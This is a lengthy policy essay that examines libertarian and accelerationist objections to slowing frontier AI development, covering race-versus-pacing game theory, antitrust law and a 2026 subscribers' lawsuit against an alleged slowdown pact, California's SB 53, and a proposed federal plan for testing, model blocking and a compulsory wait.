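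Stossel accepts that AI might kill or imprison people but thinks it unlikely. He worries more about what people would lose without AI, and quotes the author Alex Epstein on teachers and nurses who could hand their grading and paperwork to it. Both men argue against people who want to stop AI, although Amodei had written that progress would "still seem fast". Leicht describes this same confusion.

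Akintola would leave executives free to slow down, while Stossel would prefer they didn't. Libertarianism can't settle this disagreement because it is a theory about when people may use force, not about how quickly a company should release its products.

Both articles quote Adam Thierer, the advocate of permissionless innovation. He told Akintola that any plan must account for the "realpolitik of global technological control", and he told Stossel that "if we get this wrong" the Chinese are waiting, with censorship and surveillance built into their systems. Stossel uses that remark to argue against American companies slowing down, but "get this wrong" could just as easily refer to bad laws. Thierer doesn't condemn companies for slowing down in either remark, so he still belongs with the critics of coercion.

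Some of the disagreement may come from different forecasts. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz observes that opponents of the July letter want AI to go fast, but the speed they picture is not all that fast. If so, a deliberately paced industry could still move faster than they expect an unrestrained one to.

### An accelerationist argument for pacing

The writer Venkatesh Rao supported pacing on accelerationist grounds the day after Amodei's essay appeared. Rao's motto in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026) is "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". It adapts a military saying that means people who hurry lose more time to mistakes than they save. Rao does not side with the effective altruists, and four days later published an essay subtitled "EA promises to solve AI Safety. Now we have two problems."

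Slowing down could speed AI up if it prevented an accident that would make governments shut the industry down. Suppose an industry gains 10 units of capability a year if it races and 8 if it paces itself. After five years, racing has produced 50 units and pacing 40. But suppose racing has a probability p of causing an accident that shuts the industry down for three of those years, leaving it with only 20 units. Racing then produces 50 − 30p units on average. If pacing removes the risk, it produces more than racing when p is above one third. If pacing only halves the risk, p has to be above about 56 per cent.

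Someone who wants as much progress as possible could therefore favour slowing down now, if they thought a serious accident likely enough. Guillaume Verdon's comparison of accelerationists to long-term investors suggests the same conclusion. The accelerationist's goal implies an objection to restraint only when combined with the belief that slowing down now leads to less progress in the end.

| Person | Response | Would the complaint remain if companies slowed down by choice? |
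|---|---|---|
| Sacks | Slow down, but don't ask for a waiver or an approval process | No, if his words that week are a guide |
| Akintola | Do it yourselves instead of seeking regulation | Mostly not |
| Trump | Slowing down would help China | Yes |
| Huang | Run as fast as possible | Yes |
| Stossel | Regulation won't work, and America shouldn't slow down | Yes |
| Rao | Slowing down now means going faster later | He has no complaint about slowing down |
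| Karpf | The industry can't be trusted to restrain itself | Yes, because he wants the state involved |

### Why a company might not slow down alone

The companies' reply to Sacks and Akintola is that no firm can slow down alone, because its rivals would overtake it. Axios described their position as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. With two firms and made-up numbers for how well each one does, it looks like this (Firm A's result comes first):

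| | Firm B slows | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Firm A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. A does better by racing in both cases, and the same is true of B, so they both race and get 1 each. If both had slowed, they would have got 3 each.

In this game, a firm that slows down alone gets a payoff of 0, so the companies' reply is correct if the payoffs are. But the state doesn't necessarily have to step in, because the firms could agree among themselves to slow down. The same table describes two shops that would both profit from keeping prices high, which is why agreements between competitors raise antitrust questions, discussed in the next section.

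The firms may not even need a formal agreement if they meet this choice again and again. Suppose each firm slows down as long as the other does, and races forever once the other has cheated. Let d be the probability, after each round, that there will be another. A firm that keeps slowing gets 3 every round, while a firm that cheats gets 4 once and 1 in every round after that. Slowing is at least as good when

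3/(1 − d) ≥ 4 + d/(1 − d),

which simplifies to d ≥ 1/3. Two firms that expect to be competing for years can easily meet this condition.

Informal cooperation requires firms to be able to detect each other's cheating, which outside evaluators could help with. Firms must also expect the competition to continue, because one that thinks its next model will give it a permanent lead has no reason to fear later punishment. Recursive self-improvement, the development that most worries Amodei, makes that belief more plausible and therefore makes informal cooperation harder.

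The numbers measure only how well the two firms do. A critic of restraint could accept all of them and still say that patients who need new drugs are worse off when both firms slow down.

### When a leader can afford to wait

The companies' reply fails if racing is dangerous enough to the racing firm. Suppose that rushing a model costs a firm c on average in accidents it has to pay for. Racing then brings 4 − c if the rival slows and 1 − c if the rival races. If c is greater than 1, slowing is better whatever the rival does.

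This is a good argument for Sacks's view of liability, which could make companies slow down without anyone approving their models. According to Constantin, the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability from December 9, 2026, so victims won't have to prove negligence. But a court can't collect more than a company owns, and liability doesn't reduce the danger a cautious firm faces from a rival's model, whether or not the firm races.

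A large lead can also make it worthwhile for a firm to slow down alone. Suppose Firm A is so far ahead that it gets 2, not 0, when it slows down and Firm B races. B still does better by racing, but A would get only 1 if it raced too, so A should slow down. Anthropic's scaling policy already commits the company to delay in some situations where it is clearly ahead.

Probably no company had such a lead in September. Karpf wrote that Anthropic was winning the AI race, but his evidence was about profits and sales, and a company can sell more than its rivals without having a model they can't match. Sacks described the market as a duopoly of Anthropic and OpenAI, and in the spring he had judged OpenAI's new model about as capable as Mythos. If he was right, either company would have taken a large risk by slowing down for long on its own. An agreement to slow down would also have been easier to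 reach, because the two companies could have achieved most of the slowdown themselves.

Companies have nevertheless slowed down alone for short periods. OpenAI paused training after its accident in July. In November, Anthropic began waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks (Parekh 2026, *AI*). No law required either delay. Anthropic's share price was up about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, which is slight evidence that investors didn't expect the delays to ruin the company.

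These cases show that a firm can slow down alone, but not that it can do so for long. Amodei wants the law to make everyone wait 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as Anthropic chose to wait. The difference roughly indicates how much restraint the company thinks it can exercise without its rivals.

### The China argument

People who oppose slowing down often say that China won't slow down and that Chinese developers would take the lead. Both camps can use this argument, as they can other claims that restraint is futile. Critics of coercion can use it against a law, since Congress can't regulate a laboratory in Beijing. Critics of restraint can also use it against a company's own decision to wait, as Stossel does.

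The strength of the objection that a slowdown would let China catch up depends on how long the American lead is and how much of it a slowdown would use up. If American developers were six months ahead and worked at half speed while Chinese developers kept going at full speed, the lead would be gone in a year. It would last longer if Chinese developers rely on copying American models, because a slowdown would leave them less to copy. Amodei wants to protect the lead by banning sales of powerful chips to China and cracking down on smuggling and copying. A consistent critic of coercion should have doubts about the chip ban, because it would forbid a company to sell its own product.

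Some supporters of a slowdown agree that America's lead is short but draw a different conclusion from it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the lead allows, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. Amodei doesn't oppose restraint, but he rejects a pause because he doesn't want authoritarian states such as China to build powerful AI first.

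A critic who would accept a slowdown if China slowed down as well objects to falling behind, while one who would still refuse objects to restraint itself, and China is at most an extra reason. This difference may be hard to test in practice, since Amodei admits that it would be difficult to check whether either country had secret models. A critic who insists on proof that China has slowed down may therefore never have to accept a slowdown, and may be impossible to tell apart from someone who opposes restraint outright.

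## Antitrust law and agreements among developers to slow down

American antitrust law can punish rival developers for agreeing to slow down, even if they all want to. This is a problem for critics of coercion, because a government that broke up such a pact would be using force against a voluntary agreement.

### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". It applies only when separate parties agree, so a firm that decides by itself to hold back a model doesn't violate it. Nor do rivals violate it just by behaving alike. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court threw out a complaint against telephone companies that had stayed out of one another's territories, because each could have had its own reasons.

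An agreement doesn't have to be written or secret. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, naming all eight as recipients and asking them to impose minimum ticket prices on other cinemas. The distributors largely went along. The Court inferred an agreement because each distributor knew that the chain had asked the others and that the plan required all of them to take part. A public essay asking rivals to slow down resembles that letter, but a plaintiff would still have to show that the rivals committed themselves to the plan.

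The legal risk depends on how the firms design a pause. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) considers a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and notify the others, who would stop work on similar models until the danger was under control. The risk is low if each developer decides for itself whether to stop, high if they sign a contract to stop, and intermediate if each separately hires the same auditor to run the tests and trigger the pauses. Some risk remains with a shared auditor because one firm's failed test would still hold up another firm's product.

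Felstead points out that the notification, verification and penalties for cheating that make a pause effective also prove that an agreement exists. Rivals that each slow down only because they see the others doing so face less legal risk, but they have less assurance that the others will continue.

### Conduct that courts condemn outright

Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which means weighing their effects. A few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, are illegal per se, which means courts don't consider the reasons for them. A pact to stop releasing models looks a lot like an agreement to limit output.

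Suppose four developers agree to wait 90 days before releasing their next models. Under the per se rule, customers who sued would have to prove the agreement and their own losses, but not that the wait harmed competition overall. Under the rule of reason, they would first have to show such harm, perhaps because better products arrived later. The developers could then point to some benefit to competition, and the customers could reply that a milder arrangement, such as sharing test results, would have achieved it too.

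It isn't certain whether a court would condemn an agreement to slow down outright or judge it under the rule of reason. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court wrote that it ordinarily condemns limits on output outright. It applied the rule of reason to the NCAA's limits on televised football games because teams must agree on some rules to have a sport at all, though it still struck the limits down. AI developers would find this exception hard to use because each can make a product without the others' help.

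### Safety as a defence

Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. In 1986, dentists who had jointly refused to send X-rays to insurers lost with a similar argument about patient care.

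These cases are a serious problem for Amodei's argument, which is partly that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who aren't the developers' customers. But the engineers could also have pointed to people who weren't their customers, since a badly designed bridge can kill anyone who crosses it.

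Developers would do better to argue that they are setting a standard. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court accepted that private safety standards can help competition when a fair process produces them. Firms can also abuse the process, as makers of steel electrical conduit did in that case when they packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to vote down plastic conduit. A rule that every model must pass a certain test before release would therefore be easier to defend than a rule that nobody may release a model before March.

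In 1969 the Justice Department brought an antitrust suit accusing the big American carmakers of agreeing to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled. That delay exposed the public to harm, whereas supporters of an AI slowdown want to protect the public. The moral difference is large, but it may not help the developers in court if the judge considers only the effects on competition.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

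On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), they accuse the companies of agreeing to improve competing products more slowly. They want to represent other subscribers nationwide and are seeking an injunction and triple damages. If 10 million subscribers had each lost $10 of value, for example, the companies would owe $300 million once damages were tripled. Companies this large could pay that, so an order not to coordinate might matter more to them.

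The plaintiffs argue from public statements, without leaked emails or secret witnesses, that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They say that Amodei proposed it in his September 12 essay and that the heads of the other companies accepted it the same day. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs trace the coordination to the July staff letter, which mentioned competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow".

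The plaintiffs' evidence varies in quality. Musk promised nothing when he replied "Dario is right", and Altman promised only to admit outside evaluators. The most useful evidence is probably a statement by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, but companies can work together on safety without agreeing on a pace.

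Stan explains that the plaintiffs also treat Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent. This reasoning seems unfair to a company that asks permission because the law is unclear, and it gives other companies a reason not to ask.

The court does not appear to have ruled in the case as of early December 2026. The companies will probably argue, as the telephone companies did in *Twombly*, that the complaint doesn't describe an agreement.

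Huamani reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, only to companies choosing "collective restraint" over "individual accountability". Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they don't mind the companies asking Congress for regulation or for an antitrust exemption. The plaintiffs therefore make neither the libertarian objection to coercion nor the accelerationist objection to restraint, at least not in general.

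### The waiver and the "cartel"

Amodei wanted the government to mediate between the companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune. Altman welcomed federal safety rules but thought the companies could start without an exemption or new legislation. He may be right about testing, because existing law probably allows companies to discuss how to test models. But they would take a much larger risk if they agreed on how fast to improve them, and Amodei may be right that they need the government's help with that.

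Constantin reports that David Sacks, the Trump adviser who told the companies to go ahead and slow down, also told them to stop pretending the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". But in the same reply he told them to "agree" not to build superintelligence. Antitrust law is no obstacle if he meant that each company should decide separately. If he meant a real agreement, however, he was recommending the conduct for which subscribers sued the companies five days later, while opposing the waiver that might have protected them.

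Other officials were suspicious. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the exemption companies had sought from Congress and regulators as broad, although Amodei had asked for a narrow one. Outside the administration, Hanley and Arnav Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in their *Washington Monthly* article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and proposed their own structure for safety talks.

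Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that at one point earlier in 2026 senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill. The plaintiffs stated in September that Congress had enacted none.

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published antitrust experts' answers on whether a safety slowdown needs special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another cited the engineers' case and feared that if agencies could weigh safety against competition, they would soon weigh other social goals too. A third did not trust the developers to put safety first and preferred regulation in advance. The experts are anonymous and the Chamber gives no tally, so their answers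 are better evidence of the arguments than of how many antitrust lawyers hold each view.

Developers could get guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which were already revising their rules on collaboration between competitors, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. But a favorable letter from the department doesn't stop customers or state attorneys general from suing, and full protection from those suits would take an act of Congress.

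### Libertarians against antitrust

Some libertarians would reject the lawsuit regardless of these details. The economist Murray Rothbard argued in *Man, Economy, and State* (1962) that a cartel is no different in principle from an ordinary company, because in both cases people pool their property and decide together how much to produce. By this reasoning, the owners of three laboratories may agree to wait, just as the three founders of a single laboratory may.

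Rothbard also thought that cartels usually collapse unless the state supports them, because members cheat and outsiders take their customers. Hoffman (2026) makes a similar prediction about AI in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, partly because Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wants no part in such an arrangement.

Dominick Armentano, another free-market economist, studied the famous antitrust cases and found that the defendants had often been cutting prices and producing more. In *Antitrust Policy: The Case for Repeal* (1986), he called for abolishing the laws altogether. He thought they were bad economics and violated people's right to use their property and make contracts as they choose.

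On this view, a critic who objects to coercion as a matter of rights can't use antitrust law against a voluntary slowdown. Subscribers are entitled to the service they paid for, but not to next year's model by a particular date. The critic can still call the pact foolish, refuse to buy from its members or fund a competitor.

Rothbard's principles would also allow the firms to make the pact binding. He thought the law shouldn't enforce a bare promise, but that people could agree to forfeit money if they broke one. In the two-firm game from the previous section, a firm gains 1 by racing, whatever its rival does. If each firm posted a bond worth more than 1 and forfeited it by racing, both would do better to slow down, even without a regulator's order. Under current antitrust law, however, the bond would be strong evidence against the firms.

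A critic who objects to coercion because of its results can be more open to antitrust enforcement. Thierer's defence of voluntary caution, for instance, is weaker when all the leading developers wait together, so such a critic could support enforcement if it reliably kept rivals experimenting. Many free-market economists doubt that it does, including Milton Friedman, who once supported antitrust law but had concluded by 1999 that it did more harm than good.

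Antitrust enforcement could also lead to more coercion. Felstead notes that developers who stopped because a statute ordered them to would not be conspiring. If antitrust law prevents developers from agreeing to slow down, those who want an industry-wide slowdown have to ask for a statute. Critics of coercion who help defeat a voluntary agreement may therefore strengthen the case for a statute, the option they like least.

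### An exemption for a few firms

The best defence of Sacks is that he opposed a government favour rather than a voluntary agreement. As long as antitrust law applies to bakers and airlines, letting four AI companies ignore it gives them a privilege from the state. Rothbard defined monopoly as a special grant of this kind. A critic could consistently support repealing antitrust law for everyone while opposing an exemption for a few powerful companies.

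Supporters of a waiver can reply that it removes a threat of force and need not impose one on anyone else. A fifth developer could still build and sell whatever it liked. If a law is unjust, exempting one person from it does not wrong those it still binds, just as pardoning one prisoner does not wrong the others, although freeing them all would be better.

The reply succeeds only if the waiver comes without other powers. Amodei also wanted the government to impose evaluators on rival developers. If the same few companies could coordinate freely and help write the rules for other developers, the state would be strengthening their pact, and Rothbard thought cartels needed state support to survive. Opening the waiver to any developer that met published terms would remove much of the favouritism. A critic who opposed even that version and wanted to keep antitrust law would be accepting coercion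 against a voluntary pact.

### What a critic of restraint would conclude

Critics of restraint object to a pact among developers to slow down simply because it delays AI. Unless they also object to coercion, they should welcome an antitrust lawsuit against the pact and oppose a waiver that would allow it. They would fault antitrust law for doing too little, because it can't reach a company that slows down on its own.

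| | Would let the state stop the pact? | Objects to one firm waiting alone? | Objects to a law ordering the wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic of compulsion, on grounds of rights | No | No | Yes |
| Critic of compulsion, on grounds of results | Only if enforcement works well | No | Usually |
| Critic of restraint only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Critic of both, on grounds of rights | No | Yes | Yes |
| The subscribers who sued | Yes | No | Not to companies asking for one |

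Andreessen's position on using antitrust law against agreements to slow down is unclear. His manifesto lists cartels among its enemies, but he trusts markets to prevent them and doesn't ask the state to prosecute anyone.

Critics who oppose a slowdown pact for different reasons would disagree about a pact to go faster. Suppose several laboratories agreed to pool their chips and build one powerful model, and the government sued to stop them. A critic of restraint would probably want the government to lose. So would Rothbard and Armentano, but they would also have defended the slowdown pact. Someone who opposed the slowdown pact because it reduced competition should worry about this one for the same reason, even though it would speed up AI.

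## From California's SB 53 to a federal power to block models

Rival AI developers who can't safely agree to slow down can still ask legislators to make everyone do so. But laws on frontier AI differ greatly in how much they compel. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish their safety rules and follow them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to go much further by requiring outside tests and a waiting period, and by giving the government power to block models.

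Critics of compulsion can object to any rule backed by a fine, but critics of restraint have little reason to object unless the rule delays a model.

| Measure | California's SB 53 | Amodei's November 2026 plan | Critic of compulsion | Critic of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Adds risk assessments before training and internal use | Objects | Has little reason to object |
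| Follow the framework | Yes | Adds evaluators inside the company | Objects, unless the firm made the promise freely | Objects if the framework promises delay |
| Outside testing | No | Yes | Objects | Objects if models have to queue |
| Power to block training or release | No | Yes | Objects | Objects when officials use it |
| Compulsory wait | No | 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build the next | Objects | Objects |

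### What SB 53 requires, and of whom

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. The law covers "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained or started to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It places the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

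A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The framework must explain how the company recognises dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies and how it protects model weights. The company must publish and justify any material change to the framework within 30 days. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

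Frontier developers of any size must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If lives are in immediate danger, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours. They also may not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger.

A large developer that breaks these rules, or its own framework, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can sue for. The penalty clause doesn't mention smaller frontier developers. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reported in August 2026 that Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of $65 billion a year. At that rate it takes in $1 million about every eight minutes, so the bad publicity would probably hurt more than the fine.

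The law sets no safety standard. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), in *SB 53*, called the approach "very light-touch" because developers need only explain whether and how they deal with the risks. Legislators had narrowed the bill to meet objections, dropping a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required audits and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

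New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, broadly follows California's law. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, and they face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill that the legislature originally passed would also have banned the release of unreasonably risky models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, written before the act became law, found the bill narrower than SB 53 in one respect, because it covered only harm that was a "probable consequence" of the developer's actions.

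### Publishing a framework and following it

The duty to follow a framework is stricter than the duty to publish one, but some critics of compulsion will find it easier to accept. Adam Thierer, for example, could support penalising a developer that secretly broke a framework it had chosen to publish. SB 53 goes further because it also makes the company promise something. Critics who object on grounds of rights should therefore reject the duty to publish, however small the burden, while those who care about results might accept it if the information proved useful. Helen Toner expects transparency rules to be useful.

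California can fine a company for breaking its own framework but not for writing a weak one, so the legally safest course is to promise very little. Anthropic addresses such laws in documents separate from its scaling policy, which may let it make promises in the policy that the state can't punish it for breaking.

Critics of restraint have much less to object to in SB 53. The law requires no delay, since a developer may publish its report on the same day it releases the model. If a company's framework promised a 90-day wait, the state could penalise the company for releasing the model early, but the company could rewrite the framework first. Any such delay would come from the company's own rules, which a critic of restraint would dislike with or without a statute.

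Strong opposition to SB 53 is better evidence of an objection to coercion than opposition to most AI bills is, because SB 53 compels developers to do a good deal while delaying almost nothing. The evidence isn't conclusive, since someone who cares only about speed might oppose the bill for fear of what legislators would add later.

### Outside testing

Amodei had asked for stronger federal law before November. In his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he complained that AI moves much faster than politics, which he compared to Tolkien's slow-moving Treebeard. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* says he modeled this on the Federal Aviation Administration,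 which inspects aircraft designs before they enter service.

The November plan has five parts: risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and limits on the pace of the whole frontier. Parekh notes that it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. It may have a better chance in Congress than earlier proposals because Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. However, Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the White House to respond unfavorably.

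Government agencies or government-licensed private testers would examine every frontier model. The law would also require every frontier company to accept the embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed in September. A critic of compulsion must object to both requirements, and has another reason to worry about the licences because officials who choose the testers can influence the results.

Critics of restraint object to testing when it delays a model's release. If testers work alongside the company's own staff and finish when they do, there is no delay. But if there are too few testers, finished models will have to wait. David Sacks, the Trump adviser, made this objection when he predicted "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". A company that ran its own tests slowly would cause the same delay.

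Tosin Akintola, who in September had told AI executives to slow down on their own, attacked the plan in Reason on November 30. Akintola accused Anthropic of ignoring its own advice about evaluators. METR, which had assessed the company's progress earlier that month, said Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. This is a fair criticism of how much the public learned, although METR itself had seen the evidence. But it is a weak argument against compulsory access, because supporters of a mandate also object to companies deciding what outsiders can publish.

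### A power to block models

Under Amodei's plan, the government could block a company from releasing a model, training it, or using it internally if the risk to the public was unacceptable. He wants a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions.

Akintola replied that Amodei never defines "unacceptable risk" and has a short memory. The Trump administration had already restricted Anthropic's models in June, after a dispute with the company, and Akintola sees that as a warning of how far officials will go to punish firms they dislike. This objection to coercion is serious for anyone who worries about results. But the Commerce Department issued its June order without a statute specifically for that purpose, so the lack of a federal AI law did not protect Anthropic. It matters whether a new law would limit the powers officials already use or just add another.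 For a critic of compulsion, a law that let officials choose between the new process and the old one would be worse than either process alone.

In *Half the public wants to pause AI*, another article in the same magazine, Ibrahim (2026) doubts that even honest officials could use the power well. He asks why regulators should be better at measuring catastrophic risk when even AI companies struggle to do it. The point has some merit, because a company usually knows more about its model than an agency does. But if nobody can measure the risk, the company's decision to release is also a guess, and the company profits from guessing that the model is safe. Ibrahim's question doesn't settle who should bear the burden of proof, which Thierer's doctrine and Amodei's plan assign to opposite sides.

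Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, who wants much more restraint than Amodei does, concedes to these critics that disputed judgment calls are unavoidable given the state of risk science. Lifland still prefers a federal power to block models over trusting companies to weigh the public's interests against their own.

If officials never use a power to block models, critics of restraint can object only that fear of it may make companies cautious. Some libertarians consider a reckless developer the aggressor, and they could even support using the power against models that really do endanger bystanders.

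Amodei's fifth principle would tie blocking to capability thresholds set in law. A model that reached a threshold could not proceed without matching improvements in safety and security. Early scaling policies made the same if-then commitment, but here the state would enforce it against every leading developer. In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to hold back even if its rivals did not. The November plan would bind Anthropic again, along with its rivals.

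### A compulsory wait

Under Amodei's plan, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones, but could sell the model to the public in the meantime. The wait is meant to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement or understanding. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

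Forecasters disagree slightly about how much this would slow progress. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested a 60-day rule in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project and found that it delayed superintelligence by about four months. The delay was limited because researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland, using his group's modelling, expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain and come from closely related models, so their rough agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

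A critic of restraint must object to this delay, but the lives argument applies only to the new model's successors, because patients would get the new model itself immediately. The critic can also point out that the rule gains much less time than the "extra year or two" Amodei hoped for.

Anthropic's voluntary version lasts 14 days, during which safety and security staff can use the model. Gould and Bostock estimate that it would delay superintelligence by 37 days if it continued. The mathematician Olle Häggström wants far more. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h in fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85.

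A critic of compulsion must also reject a mandatory wait, but may fear it less than the power to block models. A fixed wait treats every leading company alike, whereas an official with the power to block can single one out. Friedrich Hayek, an economist Andreessen admires, preferred general rules to official discretion for this reason. Such a critic would worry more about the agency's freedom to lengthen the wait than about the first 60 days. Someone who cares only about speed would object more to the wait than to the power to block if officials seldom blocked anything, because the wait would slow every new generation of models.

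### The capture charge

Sacks has accused Anthropic of regulatory capture since at least October 2025. Two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, he wrote that the company was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups. The charge, as Kahn explains it, is that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only Anthropic can easily obey, which eliminates competition from start-ups and open-source models.

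Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, saying that a regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI". Departments of Motor Vehicles issue driving licences in the US and are notorious for their queues. He also warned that China would not adopt the same constraints. He wrote that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while "we believe it is too powerful to centralize." In December, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that he had also called the November plan "regulatory capture".

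These remarks mix the two objections. The complaint about regulatory capture concerns coercion, because capture requires a state to write the rules. The complaints about queues and falling behind China concern delay. Sacks's response to the November plan is still consistent with his September advice to slow down without Washington, because he was attacking a proposal for legislation.

Amodei replied in 2025 that SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, and that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers. He answered at more length in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker criticised him on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. By Kahn's account, Amodei wrote that Silicon Valley libertarians such as Baker tend to think all regulation slows technology and ends in regulatory capture, while people "outside of this bubble" see it as a limit on corporate power. He thought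 both views were too simple, because so much depends on what a regulation contains.

Amodei's description of libertarians conflates the belief that regulation leads to capture with opposition to a slower pace. Someone can hold the first view without the second, and would then have no complaint about Anthropic's 14-day wait. The description may fit Baker, but a reader who took it as a definition of libertarianism would expect Thierer to condemn that wait.

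Amodei also said that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow down frontier companies while helping smaller competitors. Many of the rules it has supported exempt firms below a certain revenue or training budget, or cover only the most advanced models. SB 53 does both. The lobbying over the bill also fits poorly with the claim of regulatory capture. Anthropic supported it, but the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and three other business groups opposed it unless legislators amended it. If the law simply protected big technology companies, their associations should have liked it more. The law could still have helped Anthropic against its largest rivals, especially as the company already had a framework.

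The exemptions don't fully answer Sacks's objection. A start-up that catches up with the leaders loses its exemption just when it becomes a threat to them. A compulsory test takes more time and staff than publishing a framework, and a firm that officials know well may find it easier to pass. Open models are a harder problem, because a developer that has published its weights can't withdraw them or force users to keep its safeguards. A test that requires reliable safeguards could therefore rule out open release. Amodei wants rules that leave room for open models, but the regulators who wrote the test would decide how much room to leave.

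Kahn answers the charge of regulatory capture by comparing AI with restaurants. San Francisco regulates restaurants closely, and big chains probably comply more easily than small ones, yet the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. That shows regulation and competition can coexist. But a frontier laboratory costs far more to open than a restaurant, and only a handful of firms compete at the frontier, so a small extra burden could matter more there.

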